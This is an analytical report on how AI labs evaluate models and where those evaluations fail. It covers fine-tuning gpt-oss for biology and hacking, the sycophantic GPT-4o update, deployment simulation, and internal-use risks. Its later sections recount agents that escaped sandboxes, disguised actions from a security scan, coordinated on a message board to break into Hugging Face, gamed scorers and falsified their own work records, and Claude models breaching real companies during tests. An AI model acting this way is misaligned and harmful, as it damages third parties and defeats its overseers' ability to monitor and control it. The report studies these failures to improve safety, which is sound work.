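The model tuned for hacking improved so little that the change could have been due to chance. In the simulated company networks, every model, including o3, scored zero unless it got hints. The tuned model ignored its browser in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped in only 4%. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on promising approaches. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. An attacker searching public code for flaws could perhaps make that many attempts, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

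OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions that the results helped answer. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to the High level in biology or hacking. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached that level even with OpenAI's own training methods. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues say these findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

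The second answer is stronger. OpenAI compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with competing open models that it hadn't tuned and that an attacker could have improved further. The comparison was therefore biased against gpt-oss, but the gap was still small.

The first answer depends on how hard Wallace and colleagues tried. They acknowledge that their datasets were small, their scaffolds were simple, and they didn't try training the model on the hazardous documents left out of its original training. An attacker in 2027 will have the same weights and better methods, and OpenAI can't withdraw the model. Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on comparisons with other open models, because a series of releases could reach the High level even if each adds very little to the one before.

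Even so, this test is much better than asking the released model whether it will help with a weapon, because it measures what an attacker could do with the deployment pathway OpenAI was about to open.

### Safeguards meant to survive tuning

Ideally, a developer could release weights that resist harmful training. Researchers have proposed many defences, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) sorts them by when they act.

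Some defences prepare the model before fine-tuning. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal signals during safety training, so that the model learns to behave safely despite similar disturbances later. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* combines Vaccine with a second method that reduces the effect of harmful examples on the weights. Other defences act during fine-tuning, for instance by giving suspicious examples less influence. Others repair the model afterwards. Antidote, for example, removes the weights that seem to contribute most to harmful answers.

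These methods tend to fail as fine-tuning continues. *Safety Anchor* (2026) tuned protected models on a mixture of harmless instructions and harmful demonstrations for 50 passes through the data, much longer than usual. Some existing defences had collapsed after five passes, while the paper's own method lasted for all 50.

Fifty passes is a large improvement, but the figure comes from the inventors' own test of a method they designed for fine-tuning services, where the provider runs the training and can limit how long it lasts. Someone with downloaded weights can skip any defence that acts during or after tuning. Defences built in before tuning are included in the downloaded weights, but the attacker can keep a spare copy and try again with different settings after every failure.

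A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the original training data, so that fine-tuning has less to restore. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss. Its researchers then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which was about as capable in general and had been trained on the full amount. After training both models to stop refusing, they found no clear difference in biology. But half the data may be enough to learn from, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when a developer removes nearly all of it. The researchers also found the result somewhat reassuring, because an attacker might gain equally little by putting the missing half back.

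Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach the High level if progress continues. They think safe releases will then require new ways to stop people from fine-tuning a model for particular tasks.

### Adler's argument for testing tuned versions

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thinks developers should make specially tuned versions of their closed models as well. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), he argues that testing a general-purpose model can understate the danger. He says a developer worried about new biological weapons should train a version to be good at designing them, in secure conditions, and test that version. Otherwise the developer doesn't know how capable someone else could make the model.

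Adler praised OpenAI as the only company that had promised to do this, but he could not confirm from its public reports that it was keeping the promise.

The Financial Times reported much the same in April 2025, in an article that Bernie Goldbach reposted as *Need Longer AI Testing Time*. According to the article, OpenAI had fine-tuned an older, less capable model and had never reported how newer ones such as o1 and o3-mini would score after fine-tuning. The Decoder, a news site, found one relevant result in o3-mini's safety report: GPT-4o could solve a particular biology task after fine-tuning. OpenAI replied that the field had no agreed method for such tests. It said it was confident that its own methods were the best available and that its reports were open about them.

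The evidence suggests that OpenAI only partly kept its promise. An unpublished test could change that view, but the company's reported reply to the newspaper's inquiry doesn't mention one.

Days later, on 15 April, OpenAI published its current framework, which names fine-tuning as a test method only where the company will release the weights. Adler accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*), although he was glad overall that it had updated the document.

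His criticism was fair for closed models, but OpenAI kept the narrower promise for open weights four months later, when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology and hacking.

Little seems to have changed for closed models since. The tests of GPT-5.5 and Astra relied on versions with weaker refusals, and OpenAI says that further training could raise Astra's scores. The company could still restore the broader promise when it finishes rewriting its framework.

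### Whether a helpful-only model is close enough

Tuning a model for every dangerous skill would be expensive. The Financial Times listed outside experts, special datasets, engineers' time and computing power among the costs. Outside testers also often get only a few days with a model, which would leave little time to collect data, train a new version and test it.

The tuned model is also dangerous in itself, because anyone who stole it would get the skill they wanted without having to do the tuning. OpenAI kept its tuned versions of gpt-oss private and published only a general account of the training. The risk is probably greater with hacking agents, because models have already broken out of their test environments and reached other people's systems.

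The best argument against Adler's proposal is that it may not reveal much. A helpful-only model with good prompts and tools already answers every question it can, and the gpt-oss study suggests that this setup provides most of the achievable improvement. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. On the hacking tests, the original model never refused and the browser was little use, so there was little improvement to find. The researchers tried several other methods, including training on a stronger model's successful attempts, and none added more than four percentage points.

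But gpt-oss had already had extensive general training, and OpenAI's specialised datasets were small. An attacker with better data might gain more, particularly in a narrow field that the original training barely covered. Fine-tuning may also expose a model that deliberately does badly on tests, because the training rewards correct answers.

A commenter on Adler's post also raised a difficulty that tuning can't remove. When a developer releases a model, nobody has yet built its most capable version, partly because people keep improving the scaffolds. Adler agreed, but replied that companies sometimes have specialised versions of their own and don't appear to test even those. It seems developers should at least do that, since testing a version that already exists avoids most of the cost and adds no new danger.

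The value of a tuned version depends on how close the model is to a danger threshold. Suppose the threshold on a test is 80% and the helpful-only model scores 40%. Tuning that adds four points would still leave the model well below the threshold, and the money is better spent elsewhere. If the helpful-only model scores 78%, the same four points take it over the threshold, and the developer should either make the tuned version or treat the model as dangerous without it. A developer that plans to release weights has less choice. Other people will tune the model whatever it scores, so the developer has to test a tuned version before release to find out first what they'll get.

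## Other firms' products and changes after release

Even without fine-tuning a model, a company can create a configuration that the developer never tested. It can write its own instructions, connect its own documents and offer the result to its own customers. The product may later behave differently even if the company doesn't change it, because developers keep changing their models after release.

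### A model inside another company's product

In a hypothetical example, a pharmacy chain wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about their medicines. It rents a frontier model through a cloud platform, writes instructions for it, connects a library of medicine leaflets and adds its own filter. Most of the assistant's users are over 65 and take several medicines.

| The pharmacy's choice | Original results that still apply | Original results that no longer apply | Who could test it |
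|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through a cloud platform | What the model can do, if the weights are the same | Tests of filters and monitoring that run only in the developer's own products | The cloud platform, which controls what runs around the model |
| New instructions | Capability scores, as a minimum | How often the model refuses, asks a question or oversteps | The pharmacy; the developer, on sample instructions |
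| Retrieved leaflets | What the model knows without them | The accuracy of its answers; its resistance to instructions hidden in text | The pharmacy, which has the leaflets |
| A different filter | Tests of the model with no filter | Any result for the model and the old filter together | The filter's supplier and the pharmacy |
| Older customers on several medicines | The failure rate on one kind of question | The failure rate across all questions | The pharmacy, with its pharmacists |

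The change of users is easy to overlook because the software stays the same. If the model answers one dosing question in 1,000 dangerously, a general chatbot where 1% of messages are dosing questions will give one dangerous answer per 100,000 messages. If half the messages to the pharmacy's assistant are dosing questions, it will give 50 per 100,000. The standard for a safe answer changes too. A tester who had the general public in mind might approve ibuprofen for a sore knee, which is reasonable advice for most adults but can cause serious bleeding in somebody who takes a blood thinner.

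A stricter filter can also make a product less safe. If the pharmacy blocks every message that mentions an overdose, a customer who has just taken too many tablets gets no help.

Giving the model access to leaflets is unlikely to make it better at anything catastrophic. A chemical supplier that connected it to a restricted technical library might increase its ability to help cause catastrophic harm. An argument that the model is safe because it lacks that ability wouldn't cover this case if it were based on the model alone.

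Nobody in this example is well placed to test the whole product. The developer doesn't have the leaflets or the customers. The pharmacy has both, but it probably can't get a version of the model without refusals, so it can't measure what the model could do if somebody got past its refusals. An outside evaluator would need a working copy of the pharmacy's system as well as access to the model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a system brings in many more sources of variation.

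Some firms test their own products before customers see them. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tests its customer-service agent with simulated customers. The agent sees the same tool descriptions as in the live product, but many of the tools return made-up answers in the right format. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes. The tests caught failed tool calls and a set-up that lacked a parser, the component that turns the model's text into a tool call. The model's developer would have been very unlikely to find the missing parser, because the fault was in the system around the model.

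The simulation deliberately does not test whether the tools an agent calls carry out its requests. It could show that an agent requested a freeze on the right bank card, for example, but not that the bank then froze it. A batch of 100 conversations is also small enough that a fault affecting one conversation in 200 has a 61% chance of not appearing. Nubank uses the simulation to choose between candidate versions, and relies on results with real customers to decide what to deploy.

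### Changes that release checks missed

A developer can change a released product by retraining the model, editing its standing instructions or adding a feature such as memory. Customers who build on a fixed version of a model can often keep the one they tested until the developer retires it. People who use a chat product get whichever version the developer is currently running.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI is unusually frank about how the update passed its pre-release review.

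The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw the memory feature make the sycophancy worse in some cases.

Before launch, the update generally did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users.

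The trial with users was a weak check for flattery. OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn good ratings. A model that had learned to flatter people would probably do well in both the training and the trial.

OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a fault lasting a few days could reach many people. OpenAI has since said that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and that it will treat problems like sycophancy as grounds to block one.

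xAI had a different kind of failure in July 2025, when its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. In a public apology, xAI blamed a change to the code that feeds the Grok account's model, which was live for about 16 hours. The change brought in instructions that told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending people. Grok then repeated extremist views from those posts. xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. If so, rerunning a test of the bare model after the change would have given the same result as before, and only a test with the new instructions could have caught the problem.

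Developers can edit a model's instructions quickly, which is useful in an emergency but risky at other times. OpenAI first tried to fix GPT-4o by editing its instructions, the same kind of change that caused xAI's problem.

Old results can also overstate the risks of an updated model. ETV Bharat reports that in Anthropic's Siren test, which tempts agents to leave their sandbox, Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved 25.8% of the time and Mythos 5.2 at most 1.6%.

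### Replaying old conversations with a new model

On 16 June 2026, OpenAI announced a method called Deployment Simulation, which tests a new model on conversations that people have already had with an older one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations from the product they want to simulate. They cut each one off after a message from the user and throw away what came later.
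2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Another AI model checks every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies becomes the forecast for the new model.
5. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

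The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026. It forecast the rates of 20 categories of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, such as harassment, sexual content and lying about tool use. It also made forecasts for earlier models after the fact.

The main comparison was with OpenAI's standard test, a set of difficult prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. It covers only nine categories, all forbidden content, so there were 27 changes to predict across three releases.

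| What the researchers compared | Deployment Simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Right about rise or fall, where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 (92%) | Standard test: 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Right about rise or fall, all changes | 20 of 27 (74%) | Standard test: 16 of 27 (59%) |
| Better forecast of GPT-5.4's rate, forbidden content | 6 of 9 | Standard test: 3 of 9 |
| Better forecast of GPT-5.4's rate, all categories | 11 of 20 | Assuming no change: 9 of 20 |

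The 92% is impressive, but it rests on only 13 cases. Three of the standard test's six misses were on extremism, where it had found no failures in any of the models and so could not predict a change in either direction. Without those three cases, the 92% would become nine out of ten, and the standard test would score seven out of ten.

The last row is the least favorable to the method. Overall, Deployment Simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates of misbehavior about as well as assuming they would match its predecessor's. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed a lot. Categories with large changes matter most for a release decision, but the developer doesn't know in advance which ones they will be.

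Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were also made after release. The researchers filed one set in March, then improved the method after launch and filed a second set before looking at the real results. The first set did not clearly beat the standard test.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical forecast error of 1.5-fold, so a real rate of 10 in 100,000 might have had a forecast of 15. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute errors of this size mainly to differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers can fix.

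Another, smaller error concerned emotional reliance, one of the 20 categories and a harm closely related to the GPT-4o problem. The simulation predicted that its rate would fall from 12.6 to 10.6 per 100,000, but it rose to 32.1. A developer using the method to look for a similar problem could have been wrongly reassured about this harm.

The method's simulated conversations are clearly more realistic than traditional tests. When the researchers asked a model whether each conversation was real or a test, it called 5.1% of the simulated conversations tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones. It correctly identified traditional tests at least 98.9% of the time. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test would therefore find the simulated conversations much harder to recognize as tests.

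Williams and colleagues also tracked misbehaviour week by week and found that rates often varied more during one model's time in use than between that model and its successor. Edits to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. Whatever the cause, a single figure published on launch day would be a poor guide to how the model behaved for users a month later.

### Rare failures and routes with no history

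Suppose a developer replays a million conversations and finds no failures of some serious kind. If the true failure rate is $p$ and failures are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ conversations is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For a million conversations, that is about three failures per million. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 had one conversation a week, a clean result would still have allowed for up to 1,500 failures a week. (By the same formula, 100 clean runs at Nubank would still allow a failure rate of about 3%.)

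A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would happen about 50 times a week at ChatGPT's scale, but it has a 90% chance of not appearing in the sample. Developers therefore still need experts to search for the worst cases, as OpenAI says. The company puts the practical limit of its experiments at one failure in 200,000 messages.

The limit is higher for misbehaviour that nobody has thought of. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit will notice a new kind once the sample contains ten examples of it. With about 700,000 replies, they could be confident of catching only kinds that occur at least 29 times per million replies.

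More data doesn't help with a deployment pathway that doesn't exist yet, because there are no conversations to replay before the pharmacy launches its assistant. OpenAI's main study also left out ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with attached files and all traffic through the developer interface, so the 92% may not hold for other companies' products. The method is better suited to a product's second version than its first. After six months, the pharmacy could replay its own customers' conversations before moving to a newer model.

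New features cause a similar problem. If a chatbot has never been able to access users' bank accounts, its past conversations will contain no examples of it doing so. The paper warns against treating its results as evidence about sudden changes in what a model has the means to do.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that have since changed, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI has tried using another model to simulate the tools, on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. When the simulating model had aids including the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a record of past tool responses, an AI judge could no longer distinguish simulated sessions from real ones. The judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so a stronger judge might still find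 differences.

Users' conversations are private, and OpenAI says developers usually can't share them with outside evaluators. As a substitute, the researchers tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. Choosing the better-behaved of two models from the WildChat forecasts was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use these forecasts for a rough check, but not to dispute a developer's figure with much confidence.

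### Single prompts and whole conversations

Deployment Simulation tests one reply at a time. The conversation before it is real, but the user can't react to what the new model writes. OpenAI tried simulating several turns and found that this did not meaningfully improve its estimates.

Anthropic puts far more weight on testing whole conversations. Its *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) is about tests of behaviour, not capability. The company points out that "safer than its predecessor" only means that a model scored better on tests that somebody built. Its main objection to testing single prompts, which Ryan quotes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, is that people get harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth".

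Business Standard describes an example from the paper in which a user says they want to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, but together they make it clear that the user is preparing a romance scam. Anthropic recommends having one AI model play the user and adapt to the answers of the model under test. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

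The two companies' findings are compatible. OpenAI wanted to predict average rates among ordinary users, few of whom spend five messages working towards a scam, while Anthropic is concerned with the few who do. Cisco, which sells security products, also found that models ranked differently when its attackers had several turns instead of one.

Another advantage of simulated users for companies like the pharmacy is that they don't require past traffic. Its pharmacists could describe a confused or distressed customer, and a model could play that person before the product exists. The results would depend on how well the pharmacists imagined their customers, a weakness that replaying real conversations avoids.

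Anthropic also objects to measuring safety by refusal rates, because a model that refuses every question about suicide gives no help to people who need it. It wants developers to count needless refusals as well, as SecureBio did with Astra, and to involve specialists such as psychologists in deciding what a good answer is.

Both companies' methods can use AI judges, and Anthropic warns that these make mistakes. A judge may pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning, or favour models from its own developer. OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking to judge GPT-5 and its successors, so it could have favoured them. This bias would do limited damage to the forecasts, because the same judge counted failures before and after release. But if the judge can't recognise a kind of harm, that harm would be missing from both counts, and the forecast would still look accurate.

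### Models that learn during use

All of these tests assume that the model's weights stay the same between updates. A chatbot can remember a user's name without changing the weights, because it stores the name as text that the model reads later. The pharmacy's leaflets are also stored as text, so the pharmacy can delete one that contains a dangerous mistake.

A model that learned continually would change its weights as people used it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses an imaginary coding assistant to explain what could go wrong. Security professionals sometimes object when the assistant refuses a request, often with good reason. The assistant learns that people who object are usually legitimate, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less. The refusal test run before its release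 no longer describes its behavior, even though nobody has attacked it. The assistant might also pick up hacking knowledge from the same users, or learn to behave more cautiously when a conversation looks like a test.

As of January 2026, this had not happened at scale with frontier models, and the initiative thought it was still some way off. GPT-4o's sycophancy came from a slower version of the same process, in which OpenAI collected users' ratings and then trained on them. But OpenAI could have stopped the update before release, and it had an earlier version to go back to. A developer whose model learned continuously would have to save copies regularly and work out which was the last good one.

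Continually testing a model that keeps learning could teach it to pass the tests without making it safer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several alternatives, including separating the parts of a model that hold its safety training from the parts that learn, and monitoring the internal mechanisms behind refusals. Researchers don't yet have mature tools for following these mechanisms as a model changes.

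It also suggests a limit on how far a model may drift from the tested version before somebody has to test it again. Choosing what to measure is difficult. Researchers have made models misbehave broadly through fine-tuning that changed the weights very little, so a limit on weight changes could miss a dangerous shift. A limit on changes in behaviour would be more useful, but it could cover only the behaviours that somebody had chosen to test. The developer could instead let the model learn in batches and test each updated version before it reached users, which is roughly how developers update their models now.

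## Internal use and testing before release

A developer's own employees are the first to use a new model, as they were with Astra. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls a developer's use of AI models in its own research, development and operations "internal AI use". A safety test just before public release comes too late to prevent problems during earlier internal use.

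Internal users can also use a more dangerous form of the model than customers can. Researchers work with helpful-only versions, and an internal agent may have access to the company's code and computing clusters. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, an article in the AI policy news site Transformer. Outside testers have seen little of this internal use because they have mostly tested checkpoints through an external interface.

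### METR's three risks

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues for earlier testing because a powerful model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. It compares AI with ordinary products such as cars, which companies crash-test before sale because the main danger is to the customer. Testing before release would make sense for AI too if most of the danger came from malicious customers or mass adoption. The paper describes three ways a model could harm the public before release.

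The first is theft. Anyone who steals a model's weights has the model, regardless of what release tests would have found. The developer can close a public service or stop its staff from using a model, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist. An early test can at least show how much security the weights need. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports a milder case in which outsiders used Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos with the help of information from a data breach. They did not get the weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out.

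An employee could also misuse the model. Tests of the public version's refusals and filters provide little evidence about this risk, because neither restricts an employee with a helpful-only copy. METR adds that society probably doesn't want a few people to decide in secret how to use very powerful systems.

METR's third concern is a model that acts against its developer's wishes. An internal agent might sabotage research, copy its own weights to an outside server or persuade people to help it. Some of this could happen during training. Sabotage could be very hard to notice. Transformer gives the example of a model that fudges a few numbers or hides an inconvenient result in an experiment whose right answer nobody knows in advance.

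METR wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also asked them to secure the weights, monitor internal agents and publish their policies for unreleased models. It still considered testing before release necessary but not sufficient.

The framework OpenAI published three months later requires safeguards during development only for models rated Critical.

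### The model OpenAI withdrew from its staff

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what went wrong when OpenAI gave some of its staff a model that could work alone for very long periods in 2026. The same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

In one test, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, a task taken from a public contest. OpenAI told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Posting there meant getting out of its sandbox. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a way out and then published its method. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries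 cite it.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private answers to a problem. When a security scan blocked it, it disguised what it was doing and tried again. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a safeguard that checked actions one at a time could miss the attempt. OpenAI's existing evaluations hadn't caught this kind of behaviour either.

OpenAI withdrew the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor, including a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine if it hadn't timed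 out.

OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards in the following weeks, which is encouraging. The replay is weak evidence about new kinds of failure, though, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards around failures it had already seen. Transformer calculates that OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose the GitHub incident.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

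OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026, the same day its security team linked a different set of agents to a break-in at Hugging Face. These agents had been working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

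OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report give the following sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | During training, agents begin leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service. By the 26th, some have reached the internet without permission. An internal team notices both kinds of behaviour |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run. They decide that it doesn't need to stop |
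| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the shared service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7–8 July | Hacking tests resume. Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19–21 July | An alert at OpenAI starts an investigation, which connects the agents to the break-in. OpenAI stops the tests and tells the public |

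On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the break-in affected its own data.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% used the board.

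In its first statement on the incident (2026), OpenAI said that the agents broke in to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings that counted as answers. They had read that the scorer would also check how they got each answer, so they looked for ways to get around that check. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have cheated without accessing Hugging Face.

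The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own work. The investigators found small, successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its graders and monitors rely on. Even so, a tester who reads only the transcript an agent produces can't assume it is accurate.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One hesitated to harm a real company until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others left the board because they considered the hacking unethical. A test of one agent working alone would not have revealed this pressure from other agents.

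The figures for the message board are probably more reliable than the conclusions about motive, because the investigators had a copy of the board itself. They had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they say are often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. The training incidents in May and OpenAI's response were outside the investigation's scope, so the evidence on missed warnings comes mostly from OpenAI.

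### Which tests could have applied

An evaluation before public release would not have caught the research model, because OpenAI didn't plan to release it. But OpenAI could have tested it at several earlier points.

The most obvious chance to spot the need for stronger containment was before the hacking tests began. OpenAI's later test for attacks outside the assigned task would probably have shown that models like these needed it if the test had existed in June, since Sol failed it in more than half of its runs. The training records also contained warning signs. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that severe forms of unauthorised communication had increased as training went on. Attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had also increased, and some of those had earned the model a reward.

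OpenAI could also have checked that the tasks were solvable. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its version of ExploitGym, and some may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that had learned not to give up kept looking for other ways to succeed when they had no legitimate one. AURA-Eval similarly found that models act unsafely much more often when no safe action would complete the task.

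Live monitoring might have caught what the tests missed. OpenAI already used AI monitors to read its models' written reasoning during most internal coding work, but hadn't switched them on for these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after learning what the agents had done.

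An extra alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. The staff who responded on 27 June had connected the activity to ExploitGym and an improvised message board but let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signs. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI now requires monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning that give tools to a model at Sol's level or above.

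### Breaches during other developers' tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Across six of them, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security firm that supplied the environments and later tested Astra, had left the connection open.

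| Model | What it did | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the systems were real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company that it then broke into | Considered the possibility, then decided that it was still in a simulation |
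| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warns against reading much into three different situations. It also thinks a badly configured test explains these incidents more than misaligned models do. That explanation is fair for the third case but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which had identified the systems it reached as real.

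Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, a developer would have about a 35% chance of at least one breach in 10,000 runs. The real risk is less evenly spread, since four of the six runs used the same scenario. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached had noticed anything, so similar breaches could easily go undetected at developers that haven't searched their records.

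On 5 August, Meta reported a similar incident in which one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the hack to a configuration error. Irregular, which had set up this test too, said the problem was the same one that Anthropic had disclosed and that the model hadn't escaped a sandbox, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). NPR (2026) reports that Meta wouldn't give more details of what the model did, so outsiders can't compare its behaviour with Claude's.

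Google later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, again during a test run by Irregular, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) notes on his weblog. Willison adds that Irregular was also involved in similar incidents that OpenAI disclosed. The tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google led to breaches at seven organisations, excluding the OpenAI incidents and assuming that none of the other victims overlap.

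### Assessing the test environment

All of these models broke into real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. A capability test is therefore a setting in which the model acts, and it may be the most dangerous one a developer runs, because testers switch off safeguards, give the model as much computing power as they can and tell it to attack something. They may also run thousands of copies at once.

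Anthropic now says that evaluation environments, including those supplied by outside firms, increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal standards on containment.

The test environment needs its own risk assessment, because a score on a test like ExploitGym doesn't measure what the model could reach if it succeeded. The developer needs to work that out before starting the test. It can then check that the network is closed, without relying on the supplier's word or the instructions. It should also look for impossible tasks, tell the agents which systems are off limits and decide who has the authority to stop a run.

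The developer has to judge how dangerous the model is before running the test that measures the danger. One answer is to begin with a few short runs and expand only if they go well. OpenAI found that agents given more reasoning were more likely to join the message board, so short runs should be safer. But they will also understate what the model can do, so the developer still has to do longer runs, which raise the risk again.

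None of these incidents shows how ChatGPT or Claude behaves for an ordinary customer. The OpenAI agents ran without the company's usual hacking filters, product instructions or automatic review of risky actions. In preliminary experiments, adding OpenAI's product instructions and software cut the rate of attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure more than 100-fold. Anthropic's models kept their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that normally accompany them. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour.

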